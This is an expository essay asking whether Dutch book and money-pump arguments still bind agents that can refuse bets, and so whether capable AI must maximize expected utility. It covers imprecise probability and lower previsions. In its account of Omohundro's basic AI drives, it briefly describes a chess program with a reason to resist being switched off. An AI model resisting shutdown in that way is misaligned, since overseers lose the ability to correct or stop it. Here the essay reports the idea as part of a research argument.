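# Do Dutch book arguments bind agents that can refuse bets?

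## Bets, sure losses and the argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers and statisticians use the idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Some writers on artificial intelligence combine it with similar arguments about preferences to conclude that very capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. Both arguments assume that an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, takes the bets it is offered, but real agents can usually decline.

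Suppose Vera does not know whether a cargo ship docked in Rotterdam yesterday. A friend describes a contract that pays 1 euro if the ship docked and nothing otherwise, and asks her for a fair price. She answers 0.5 euros. A stranger overhears and offers to trade at that price, but he wants to choose whether to buy the contract from her or sell it to her. He may have come straight from the harbour, or he may just like betting.

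The contract is a ticket on A, the claim that the ship docked. It pays 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. The stranger is asking Vera for a two-sided price, at which she will buy or sell as he chooses. If she names 0.5 and he knows the answer, he will buy when A is true and sell when A is false, and she will lose 0.5 either way. If he is guessing, her gains and losses cancel out on average. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he knows, her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per ticket. The people most eager to accept an offer are often those who know that it is bad for whoever made it, a problem economists call adverse selection.

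That 0.1 is an expected loss, meaning a loss on average. Vera could still come out ahead, for instance if the stranger is guessing and guesses wrong. A sure loss is a loss in every possible outcome. Suppose Vera's two-sided prices were 0.6 for a ticket on A and 0.7 for a ticket on not-A. Someone who knows nothing about shipping could sell her both tickets for 1.3. Exactly one of them pays out 1, so she loses 0.3 whether or not the ship docked. Together, the two sales are a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to the Dutch book theorem, two-sided prices are safe from every Dutch book only if they obey the probability axioms. Prices that obey the axioms are called coherent. Prices of 0.5 on A and 0.5 on not-A are coherent, but Vera would still lose an average of 0.1 per ticket to the stranger.

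She can also refuse to deal with him, or she can name a buying price, the most she will pay for the ticket, and a higher selling price, the least she will accept for it. If her buying price is 0.3 and her selling price is 0.7, she will neither buy nor sell at any price in between. Traders call these prices the bid and the ask, and theorists of imprecise probability call them lower and upper probabilities.

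The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main proponents of the argument about AI, acknowledges this difficulty. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he explains Dutch books through a market maker who buys and sells tickets on a proposition A at one price, and he imagines a reader objecting that no sane bookmaker would do this. He agrees that it is a bad idea in real life, because a counterparty who knows more can pick the profitable side, and an intelligent stranger's wish to buy should itself raise one's estimate that A is true. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument, which assumes only that an agent prefers more apples to fewer.

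### Expected utility

That longer argument ends in expected utility, a general rule for choosing under uncertainty. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the standard formula. For an act a,

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s_a), summed over all states s.

A state s is one way the world could be, and Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, its degree of belief expressed as a probability. The outcome of doing act a when s is the true state is s_a, and U(s_a) is the utility of that outcome, a number for how desirable the agent finds it. An act's expected utility is the sum of Cr(s) × U(s_a) over all states, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

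Suppose Vera's credence in A is 0.6 and she can choose to buy or sell one ticket at 0.5. This time, the stranger's offer gives her no new information. If her utility is just money, buying has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1, so she should buy. Now suppose instead that she needs her coins for the tram home, so losing 0.5 has a utility of −1, while gaining 0.5 still has a utility of 0.5.

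| Act | Result if the ship docked | Result if it did not | EU when utility is money | EU when she needs her tram fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sell at 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tram fare is at stake, refusing has the highest expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer can therefore turn down both sides of a bet, so a single refusal is not evidence that an agent departs from the theory.

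Vera need not do any of this arithmetic. An agent might calculate expected utilities from explicit credences and utilities, or it might only act as if it did. Bales assumes only the second, because that is enough to predict behaviour. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator funds every project that saves more than one life per $500,000 and rejects every project that saves fewer, an observer can describe those choices as putting a consistent price on a life, even if the administrator has never thought of a figure and finds the idea of such a price repugnant.

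### From bets to predictions about AI

Applying betting arguments to machines goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He drew on the economic theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began in the 1940s and that Leonard Savage and others extended, which holds that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as an expected-utility maximizer. In a September 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro admitted that this theory does not transfer easily to machines, since it is hard to show that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. He considered it a much stronger argument that violating the axioms will leave a system worse off.

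So Omohundro rebuilt the theory around what he called vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is anything that uses up a system's resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit from the system's own point of view. In his simplest case, a traveller prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. When outcomes are uncertain, the vulnerabilities are what he called "Dutch bets", on which a bookmaker wins money however the roulette wheel spins. He stated as a theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, meaning one that maximizes expected utility.

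Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, explained why an AI system would lose its vulnerabilities even though people and animals keep many of theirs. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Natural selection would remove that habit only if birds evolved among shiny bumpers. A system that can rewrite its own code could look for weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, and would have an incentive to remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. He considered a system exploited when it gives up resources and gets nothing in return that it values itself.

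In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improving systems converge on a design from von Neumann's economics, and that they then show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. He wanted this result because it would make unfamiliar machines predictable. *The basic AI drives* (2008) presented the drives as tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example is a chess program that maximizes the number of games it wins. It would win no more games if it were switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off, even though its programmer never thought of this.

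Yudkowsky widened the argument in 2015 in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. His traveller pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. Staying put dominates the trip, which is worse in one respect and better in none. Programmers may notice such waste and fix it, or a training process that rewards results may remove it, so the system need not correct itself and nobody involved has to know the theorems. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real system. But a more capable system could find and remove any violation that humans could predict in advance, so he expected only that it would look consistent to us.

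Bales draws on both men for a version with explicit premises, which he then examines one by one. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean systems at least roughly comparable to humans across cognitive tasks. Behind it stands a representation theorem, a proof that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The premises are these:

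1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an argument shows that an agent who violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.
2. Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way. The reason on offer is that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will put a great deal of work into making AGI competent, and exploitable behaviour gets in the way of competence.
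3. Informativeness: knowing that AGI will act as if it maximizes expected utility helps people to make useful predictions about what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that AGI will satisfy all four axioms, and by the representation theorem it will then act as if it maximizes expected utility. Informativeness makes this conclusion practically interesting. Dutch books concern the credences in the expected utility formula, while money pumps like the taxi rides concern the preferences that the formula is meant to represent. In both, the agent loses because it accepts the offer at every step.

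### Three meanings of coherence

Yudkowsky's two essays both have "coherent" in their titles, and much of the later debate is about "coherence arguments". People use the word for at least three claims: that an agent's prices obey the probability axioms, that its choices fit a utility function, and that its behaviour is goal-directed. One of these can be true of an agent when the others are not, and the freedom to refuse bets affects each differently.

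The claim about prices concerns only belief. Vera could quote coherent prices on every ship in the harbour and still prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. Yudkowsky uses these preferences as an example because no scores for the three pizzas can represent them. Refusal matters because the probability axioms, in their ordinary form, constrain one number per ticket. If Vera buys at 0.3, sells at 0.7 and refuses in between, she has given two numbers for A, and it is not immediately clear what rules, if any, those numbers must follow.

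A utility function has to account for every kind of choice, including refusals, and the tram-fare example shows that it sometimes can. But some agents refuse for another reason. Suppose Vera will not swap her umbrella for the ticket, would not swap the ticket for her umbrella if she held the ticket instead, and would give the same two answers if the stranger added five cents to whichever item he was offering. She does not prefer either item, and she is not indifferent between them, since she would then accept the swap that came with five cents. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps, so the question is whether an agent that has them, and can decline trades, must ever end up worse off as a result. Declining can also leave an agent worse off. Yudkowsky points out that an agent which will not give up one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples has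 made a dominated choice.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Fears about a chess program that resists its off switch depend on behaviour of this kind. Fitting a utility function is a much weaker condition. In setting out an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Grace describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, also concludes that coherence does not by itself logically require goal-directedness. Grace argues, however, that coherence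 makes goal-directedness more likely.

We can't infer much about an agent's goals from its refusals alone. A machine that turns down every trade will never lose money to a bookmaker, but it may have no goals, or it may be saving its money for a project. We therefore need to establish which constraints on belief and preference still hold for agents that can refuse bets, and whether those constraints are strong enough to support a prediction that capable AI systems will be goal-directed maximizers of expected utility.

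## The Dutch book theorem and its assumption that the agent takes either side

If Vera quotes a two-sided price of 0.6 for each of the tickets on A and not-A, the stranger can sell her both for 1.2, and she loses 0.2 for certain. If she quotes 0.4 for each ticket instead, he buys both from her. She collects 0.8, pays out 1, and again loses 0.2.

When her prices are 0.4, Vera can avoid the loss by refusing to sell. If 0.4 is only the most she will pay, the stranger can only sell her the pair for 0.8, which gains her 0.2. Refusing to sell doesn't help her when her prices are 0.6, because that loss comes from buying. The probability axioms require the prices of A and not-A to add up to exactly 1. An agent that buys at its prices has a reason to keep the total from rising above 1, but it has a reason to keep the total from falling below 1 only if it also sells at those prices.

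### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem covers every violation of the axioms. The philosopher Hájek proves it in *Dutch Book Arguments* by giving, for each kind of violation, a recipe for combining bets at the agent's own prices into a sure loss. The table below applies his recipes to Vera's tickets, splitting A into two incompatible claims, that the ship docked before noon and that it docked after noon.

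| Axiom | Vera's prices | Trades that guarantee a loss |
|---|---|---|
| No price is below 0 | −0.1 for A | She sells the ticket, which means paying someone 0.1 to take it |
| A ticket on a certainty costs 1 | 0.9 for "A or not-A" | She sells the ticket for 0.9 and pays out 1 |
| A ticket on a certainty costs 1 | 1.1 for "A or not-A" | She buys the ticket for 1.1 and receives 1 |
| Prices of incompatible claims add up | 0.2 before noon, 0.3 after noon, 0.6 for A | She sells the two separate tickets for 0.5 and buys the ticket on A for 0.6 |
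| Prices of incompatible claims add up | 0.2 before noon, 0.3 after noon, 0.4 for A | She buys the two separate tickets for 0.5 and sells the ticket on A for 0.4 |

In the last two rows the payouts cancel, so Vera loses the 0.1 difference in price. Four of the five books work only if she sells at least one ticket.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that an agent with coherent prices can't be Dutch booked. If prices are probabilities, the expected payout of every ticket equals its price, so each purchase or sale has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of them. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists. Hájek thinks people neglect the converse, although the argument fails without it. If everyone were open to Dutch books, being open to one would be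 no reason to change one's prices. He compares this to warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, when those who keep the rule will die too.

These theorems are about prices. To draw a conclusion about belief, philosophers add a betting scenario, and Armendt (1993) sets out its assumptions in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. The agent announces its prices and commits itself to bets at those prices for stakes of any size. Its opponent knows the prices but has no information about the world that the agent lacks.

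Large stakes matter mainly because they magnify small mistakes. A sure loss of 0.001 per ticket is trivial on one ticket but comes to 1,000 on a million tickets. The limit on the bookie's information excludes the man who has come straight from the harbour. Rabinowicz, writing about exploitation arguments in general, likewise describes a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. Hájek thinks the theorem itself doesn't need this limit, because knowing the outcome does not help a bookie construct a Dutch book. A bookie who knows the outcome can take Vera's money, but if her prices are coherent, she would have won money on the same bets under some other outcome.

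The commitment to take either side of a bet is harder to justify. The computer scientist Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, identifies it as an implicit assumption of the argument and notes that bid and ask prices in the stock market can differ. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* calls the existence of a single fair price for every claim "a very strong assumption" that is almost certainly false outside a narrow range of betting situations.

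### Four conditions on preference

Halpern's 2003 textbook *Reasoning about Uncertainty* contains a version of the theorem that isolates this assumption. The philosopher Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, uses it to defend agents that refuse. It concerns preferences between bets. The opposite of buying a ticket on A at 0.4 is selling that ticket at 0.4, which has the same results as buying a ticket on not-A at 0.6. Bradley counts a bet as acceptable when the agent weakly prefers it to its opposite, meaning that the agent regards it as at least as good. The agent's price for a ticket is the highest at which it finds buying acceptable. There are four conditions:

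- Dominance: the agent prefers a set of bets that leaves it with more money in every outcome, and weakly prefers one that never leaves it with less.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Complementarity: for any ticket at any price, the agent weakly prefers buying to selling or selling to buying.
- The package principle: if the agent weakly prefers each bet on one list to the matching bet on another list, it weakly prefers the whole of the one list to the whole of the other.

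An agent that satisfies all four conditions has coherent prices. Vera's examples show which conditions rule out which incoherent prices. Suppose her price is 0.6 for each of A and not-A. She prefers buying each ticket at 0.6 to selling it, so by the package principle she prefers buying both to selling both. But buying both loses 0.2 in every outcome and selling both gains 0.2, so dominance requires the opposite preference, and this conflict arises without using complementarity.

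Comparing different tickets requires transitivity. Suppose Vera's prices are 0.2 for docking before noon, 0.3 for docking after noon and 0.4 for A. Buying a ticket on A at 0.5 has the same results as buying the other two tickets at 0.2 and 0.3. By the package principle, Vera prefers buying those two to selling them, and selling them has the same results as selling a ticket on A at 0.5. By transitivity, she must weakly prefer buying a ticket on A at 0.5 to selling it at that price, so her price for A cannot be as low as 0.4. This argument does not use complementarity either.

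Now suppose her price is 0.4 for each of A and not-A. At 0.5 she does not weakly prefer buying a ticket on A to selling it, because 0.5 is more than she will pay. By complementarity, she must then prefer selling it at 0.5. But that is the same bet as buying a ticket on not-A at 0.5, and 0.5 is also more than she will pay for that ticket. Complementarity makes these prices inconsistent, because without it she could refuse both to buy and to sell.

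An agent can refuse both sides of a bet and still satisfy the other three conditions. Suppose Vera weakly prefers one set of bets to another only if its expected value is at least as high for every probability of A from 0.3 to 0.7. A set that never does worse than another passes this test, so she satisfies dominance. If X passes against Y and Y passes against Z, then X passes against Z, so she satisfies transitivity. She also satisfies the package principle, because the test holds for lists of bets when it holds for the individual bets. At a price of 0.5, however, buying has the higher expected value if the probability of A is 0.7, and selling does if it is 0.3, so she prefers neither and refuses both. Bradley proves that the three remaining conditions still constrain what she will pay, though less tightly than the probability axioms do.

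Not every refusal breaks complementarity. When Vera needed her coins for the tram, buying had an expected utility of −0.1 and selling −0.4. She preferred buying to selling, as complementarity requires, but refused both. Bradley anticipates a similar worry, that someone may prefer lukewarm coffee to cold coffee and want neither. He replies that comparing a bet with its opposite is more like comparing lukewarm coffee with no lukewarm coffee. That reply depends on his assumption that money is all that matters and that every euro counts equally. Buying and selling at the same price then have equal and opposite expected values, so an agent with a single probability always finds at least one side acceptable. Because Vera needs her coins for the tram, her expected utilities are not equal and opposite, and she can find both sides unacceptable.

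Bradley's own objection to complementarity concerns missing evidence. He imagines an urn with 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. A very cautious agent might pay nothing for a ticket on yellow or a ticket on blue, since there may be no marbles of that colour. Complementarity would then commit it to paying 0.9 for a ticket on not-yellow and 0.9 for a ticket on not-blue. It would also gladly pay 0.6 for a ticket on not-red. The three tickets cost 2.4, exactly two of them pay out, and the agent loses 0.4. Bradley does not endorse such extreme caution, but he thinks the agent declines to bet on yellow because it knows too little about yellow, which is no reason to bet heavily against it.

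Bradley agrees that an agent forced to choose a side of every bet would have to obey the axioms or lose money, but he doubts that forced choices measure belief. If Vera had to trade every ticket at a price of either 0 or 1, she could avoid Dutch books only by treating every claim as certainly true or certainly false, but that wouldn't show that she has no doubts about ships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a related case in which an agent must name a price for a claim it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes the agent to a sure loss, so it may do better to guess 0 or 1, even if its evidence favours neither.

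### Refusing to complete the set

Vera can also refuse bets in a way that violates the package principle. Suppose she prices tickets on A and not-A at 0.6 each and buys the ticket on A. Adding a ticket on not-A would guarantee her a payout of 1. If she values her first ticket at 0.6, the second is worth only 0.4 to her, so she declines to pay 0.6 for it. This refusal blocks the Dutch book that refusing to sell could not block.

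Frederic Schick objected, in a 1986 article on Dutch bookies and money pumps, that the value of a set of bets need not equal the sum of their separate values. An agent may value two bets at 0.6 each without valuing the pair at 1.2. Such an agent can avoid a Dutch book even though its prices for the separate bets violate the probability axioms. Suppose Vera has 1 euro and the tram home costs 0.5. She might pay 0.5 for a bet on one ship or for a bet on another, but not for both, because she could then be left without the tram fare. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives a stranger example, in which an agent that has bet a large sum that it will buy no more bets today may turn down any further bet, however cheap.

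The philosopher Skyrms, in *Coherence*, replies that these cases show something about money or goods, and nothing about belief. Similarly, a quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol does not make two quarts of fluid, but this does not refute arithmetic. If the tickets paid in units of utility, the payouts would already take account of the walk home, and the value of several bets together would be the sum of their separate values. Hájek objects that utilities usually come from a representation theorem, which already derives probabilities from axioms about preference, so the Dutch book argument adds little. Those axioms normally include completeness, which an agent with preferential gaps does not satisfy.

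Armendt also replies that someone who dislikes risking two losses at once should equally dislike doubling the stake on one ticket, and so should already have rejected the stipulation that prices hold at any stake. He admits that this explains only why a pair of bets might be worth less than the sum of its parts. It doesn't rule out the pair being worth more, though he finds it harder to think of plausible examples of that.

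Vera cannot defend pricing A and not-A at 0.6 each by appealing to the tram fare or a dislike of large losses. The two tickets together carry no risk, so neither consideration gives her a reason to value the pair at less than the sum of her prices. She can avoid losing money by declining the second ticket, but her prices for the separate tickets remain hard to justify.

### Refusing the bookie and refusing the price

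Many defenders of the argument think it survives an agent's refusal to bet, because they don't take its point to be about losses. In *Why conditionalize?*, written as a course handout in 1972, Lewis (1999) remarks that few people try to exploit others with Dutch books, and that anyone who sees such a person coming can refuse to do business with them. He argues that a person open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions" about the expected value of a single transaction, which he considers irrational even if it is never risky.

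This idea comes from Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" introduced the Dutch book argument. Ramsey objected that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. Skyrms accordingly treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the Dutch book as a symptom of an underlying fault. Armendt calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, both of which guide choice.

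Vera's two-sided prices of 0.6 fit this description. She values the pair of tickets at 1.2 when she adds the prices and at 1 when she considers what the pair pays. She can hold both valuations even if she avoids strangers for the rest of her life. The same is true if her two-sided prices are 0.4, which add up to 0.8.

But suppose she has no single price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket. She will pay up to 0.4 for either ticket and will sell either for 0.6 or more. Her buying prices imply that the pair is worth at least 0.8, and her selling prices imply that it is worth at most 1.2. The pair is worth 1, which is consistent with both limits. She has limited the value of each ticket without settling on an exact value, so she does not hold two contradictory valuations. If her buying prices were 0.6, however, they would imply that the pair is worth at least 1.2, which contradicts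 what she knows about the payout even if she names no selling price.

Treating a Dutch book as a sign of inconsistency does not restore the part of the argument that is lost when an agent can refuse bets. Lewis has an answer for someone who has two-sided prices but avoids bookies. It doesn't apply to someone without such prices, because he derives the contradiction by assuming that a person's degree of belief is the price at which that person would either buy or sell. Armendt explicitly sets vague beliefs aside and suggests that good rules for precise beliefs govern vaguer ones indirectly. Vera's limits of 0.4 and 0.6 would pass an indirect test of this kind, because if she later settles on any credence in A between them, she can give not-A the remainder and stay within her limits for both tickets.

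The philosopher Brian Hedden found that the step from beliefs to prices assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual calculation of a fair price assumes that an agent's credences in A and not-A add up to 1. Suppose Vera's credence is 0.4 in each, and she weighs the possible gain from buying a bet on A at price x by her credence in A and the possible loss by her credence in not-A. She breaks even when 0.4 × (1 − x) = 0.4 × x, which makes x 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for not-A. Her prices add up to 1, so no one can make a Dutch book from them, even though her credences break the probability axioms.

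Some people open to sure losses also do not seem to value anything in two ways. The encyclopedia's example is someone who has some doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they have not heard that it was proved. If they sold a ticket on it at 0.9, they would be certain to lose money. Yet on some accounts of what a belief is about, they have made only one judgement about one claim, so their fault looks more like ignorance of mathematics than inconsistent valuation.

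Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, tests a similar defence of money pumps. In Johan Gustafsson's version there is no exploiter. A person with circular preferences must choose from three options at once, so they have no trade to refuse, and whichever option they take, they prefer another. Levy answers that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but he can choose Rome from all three without regret. Levy concludes that the objections to money pumps remain even without an exploiter.

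### Bets placed over time

In Lewis's own Dutch book, the bookie places bets over time. The book supports conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Under this rule, when an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) / P(E).

Let E be the claim that the harbour café stayed open late, which Vera will check tonight. Her credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in "A and E" is 0.4, so her credence in A given E is 0.8. But she plans to price a ticket on A at only 0.6 if she learns that E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Lewis's book that adds one bet to spread the loss evenly. In Vera's case it has four steps:

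1. The bookie sells her a ticket on "A and E" for 0.4.
2. He sells her a contract that pays 0.8 if E is false, for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
3. He sells her a contract that pays 0.2 if E is true, for 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
4. If E turns out to be true, he buys back the ticket from the first step at her new price of 0.6.

Vera pays 0.9 at the start. If E is false, she receives 0.8 from the second contract. If E is true, she receives 0.2 from the third step and 0.6 from the fourth. She loses 0.1 either way. If she planned to price the ticket above 0.8, he would reverse the trades. Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent that conditionalizes is safe from books of this kind.

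The bookie again needs no superior knowledge of the world, since Vera will also find out about the café. Lewis thinks that if the bookie could learn something that she could not, exploiting her would not count against her rationality. The bookie does need to know in advance how she will change her price, so his strategy does not work against an agent with no fixed plan. Lewis replies that being unable to predict one's own response to evidence is a different kind of irrationality. Dmitri Gallow found a further limit in 2019. Even an agent that conditionalizes may be open to a book if the pieces of evidence it might receive can overlap.

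It is also less obvious that a Dutch book made over time reveals an inconsistency. David Christensen points out that a husband and wife can disagree about a bet, and so expose themselves jointly to a Dutch book, without either being irrational. The same may be true of a person's present and future selves. Skyrms argues that the conflict already exists before Vera checks the café, because she has one price for a bet on A that is called off if E is false, and a plan that implies another price for the same bet.

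Vera can refuse at two points. She might foresee the whole sequence and decline the opening trades, as Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued. Hájek reports that Skyrms answered by showing how the bookie can ensure that she loses anyway. Maher then replied that accepting a sure loss is not irrational unless a better option was available. Vera can also decline the last trade. Suppose that, after learning E, she will pay no more than 0.5 for a ticket on A and sell one for no less than 0.9. The bookie then has to pay 0.9 to buy the ticket back, and she ends up 0.2 ahead. Reversing the trades does not help him, because he would have to sell her the ticket at the end for 0.5 or less. To make money from her after she learns E, he needs her to buy a ticket for more than 0.8 or sell one for less, and she will do neither.

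## Separate buying and selling prices: what imprecise-probability theory still requires

An agent that can refuse bets may have different buying and selling prices for the same ticket. Theorists of imprecise probability have worked out which pairs of prices are still open to criticism, and they state their results for gambles. A gamble is a contract whose payout, which may be negative, depends on what turns out to be true. A ticket is a gamble that pays only 1 or 0. The lower prevision of a gamble f, written L(f), is the upper limit of the prices at which the agent will buy it. The upper prevision, U(f), is the lower limit of the prices at which the agent will sell it. "Prevision" is Bruno de Finetti's word for an expected value. The agent will buy f at any price below L(f) and sell it at any price above U(f), but the theory leaves open what the agent does at exactly those prices.

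Selling f for some price has the same results as buying the opposite gamble, −f, for minus that price. An agent that cares only about results should treat the two trades alike, so

U(f) = −L(−f), and for tickets U(A) = 1 − L(not-A).

If Vera will pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on not-A, she should sell a ticket on A for anything above 0.7. A complete list of buying prices therefore fixes the selling prices too, and theorists usually work with buying prices alone.

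De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be happy to sell at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961 and let the two prices differ. Smith proposed to test the strength of people's beliefs by the odds at which they are prepared to bet. The resulting probabilities obey the classical laws but lie within intervals instead of having precise values. The economist Zappia reports that Savage and de Finetti discussed in private how to deal with Smith. Savage never really took up the issue in print, though he was ready to consider more realistic axioms if his critics could supply them.

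Wheeler recounts in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* that Peter Williams reached the two-price idea independently. Williams reworked de Finetti's theory with lower and upper previsions in a 1975 paper that did not appear in print until 2007. Peter Walley built a full theory of statistical reasoning on these foundations in a 1991 book, and most later work starts from his definitions.

### Losing for certain and underpricing

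In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda derives Walley's requirements from three assumptions. The agent rejects any transaction that loses whatever happens. If it accepts a transaction, it also accepts any other that pays more in every outcome. And it accepts any combination of acceptable transactions, at any positive stakes. The last assumption resembles the package principle, and it is plausible only if payouts are in units of utility, so that needing a particular sum, such as a tram fare, makes no difference. Miranda's example is a game-show contestant who is playing for prizes of up to 10,000 euros and has already won 50,000. The earlier winnings are included only so that money can stand in for utility.

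The weaker of Walley's two requirements is avoiding sure loss. For any list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ, with repeats allowed,

max over outcomes of Σ [fᵢ − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Each bracket is the net result of buying one gamble at the agent's highest price, so there must be at least one outcome in which the purchases together do not lose money. (If there are infinitely many outcomes, a supremum replaces the maximum.) Suppose Vera will pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the ship docks before noon, 0.3 for one that pays 1 if it docks after noon, and 0.3 for one that pays 1 if it does not dock at all. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if she buys all three for 1.1, she is certain to lose 0.1. Refusing to sell does not protect her, because the loss comes entirely from her purchases.

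Now suppose someone will draw a marble from an urn of red, yellow and blue marbles. Vera's buying prices are 0.3 for a ticket on red, 0.2 for a ticket on yellow and 0.4 for a ticket on "red or yellow". No combination of purchases at these prices loses in every outcome. But she is willing to buy the first two tickets together for 0.5, and they pay exactly what the third pays, so her price of 0.4 for the third is too low.

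Walley's stronger requirement, coherence, rules this out. For any gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ and any whole number m ≥ 0,

max over outcomes of { Σ [fᵢ − L(fᵢ)] − m [f₀ − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the tickets on red and yellow, f₀ the ticket on "red or yellow", and m = 1. The payouts cancel, leaving −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.1 whatever the colour, so Vera's prices fail the condition. She has underpriced the third ticket by 0.1. Nobody can take this 0.1 from her, because the 0.4 comes from selling that ticket, and she has not agreed to sell it at that price.

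*Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) shows that these requirements closely resemble the one for two-sided prices. Each requires the agent's gain, Σ sᵢ[fᵢ − price of fᵢ], to be non-negative in at least one outcome, where a positive stake sᵢ is a purchase and a negative stake is a sale. The requirements differ only in how many stakes may be negative.

| Requirement | Negative stakes allowed | What it rules out |
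|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sure loss | None | Purchases that together lose for certain |
| Walley's coherence | At most one | Also a buying price lower than the other prices imply |
| Coherent two-sided prices | Any number | Also losses that need several sales |

Miranda gives an example in which the number of sales matters. He defines four gambles and prices each at 0. An agent that only buys at these prices, or only sells at them, satisfies Walley's coherence. But the first two gambles together always pay 1 less than the other two, so an agent that both buys and sells at 0 can buy the first pair, sell the second pair and lose 1 for certain.

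Vera's prices of 0.3 for red, 0.2 for yellow and 0.4 for "red or yellow" underprice the last ticket, but a bookie cannot use this to take money from her. At worst, she turns down "red or yellow" at 0.45, a good deal by her own standards. The better argument against underpricing is Ramsey's, that her choices should not depend on the form in which the options are offered. She will pay 0.5 for a payout when it comes as two tickets but only 0.4 when it comes as one. An agent that cared only about being safe from bookies would have no reason to correct this, so the case for Walley's coherence rests on consistency as well as on the threat of loss.

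### Natural extension

The correction itself is mechanical. Natural extension works out what an agent's existing prices commit it to paying for any other gamble. E(f), the natural extension for f, is the highest price μ for which

f − μ ≥ Σ λᵢ [gᵢ − L(gᵢ)] in every outcome,

for some gambles gᵢ that the agent has already priced and some stakes λᵢ ≥ 0. The right-hand side is a combination of purchases the agent already accepts. Buying f at μ does at least as well in every outcome, so the agent should accept that too. If f is the ticket on "red or yellow", one ticket each on red and yellow makes the right-hand side equal to f − 0.5, so E(f) is at least 0.5. No other combination of Vera's purchases justifies a higher price.

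The table shows the natural extension of all her prices, with selling prices calculated from the buying prices on the opposite claims.

| Ticket | Vera's stated buying price | Buying price after extension | Selling price after extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Blue | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red or blue | none | 0.3 | 0.8 |
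| Yellow or blue | none | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Vera never mentioned blue, yet she is committed to selling a ticket on blue for anything above 0.5, since that amounts to buying "red or yellow" for less than 0.5. Natural extension adds no opinions beyond those her prices imply. Every other coherent price list compatible with what she said has buying prices at least as high as those natural extension gives.

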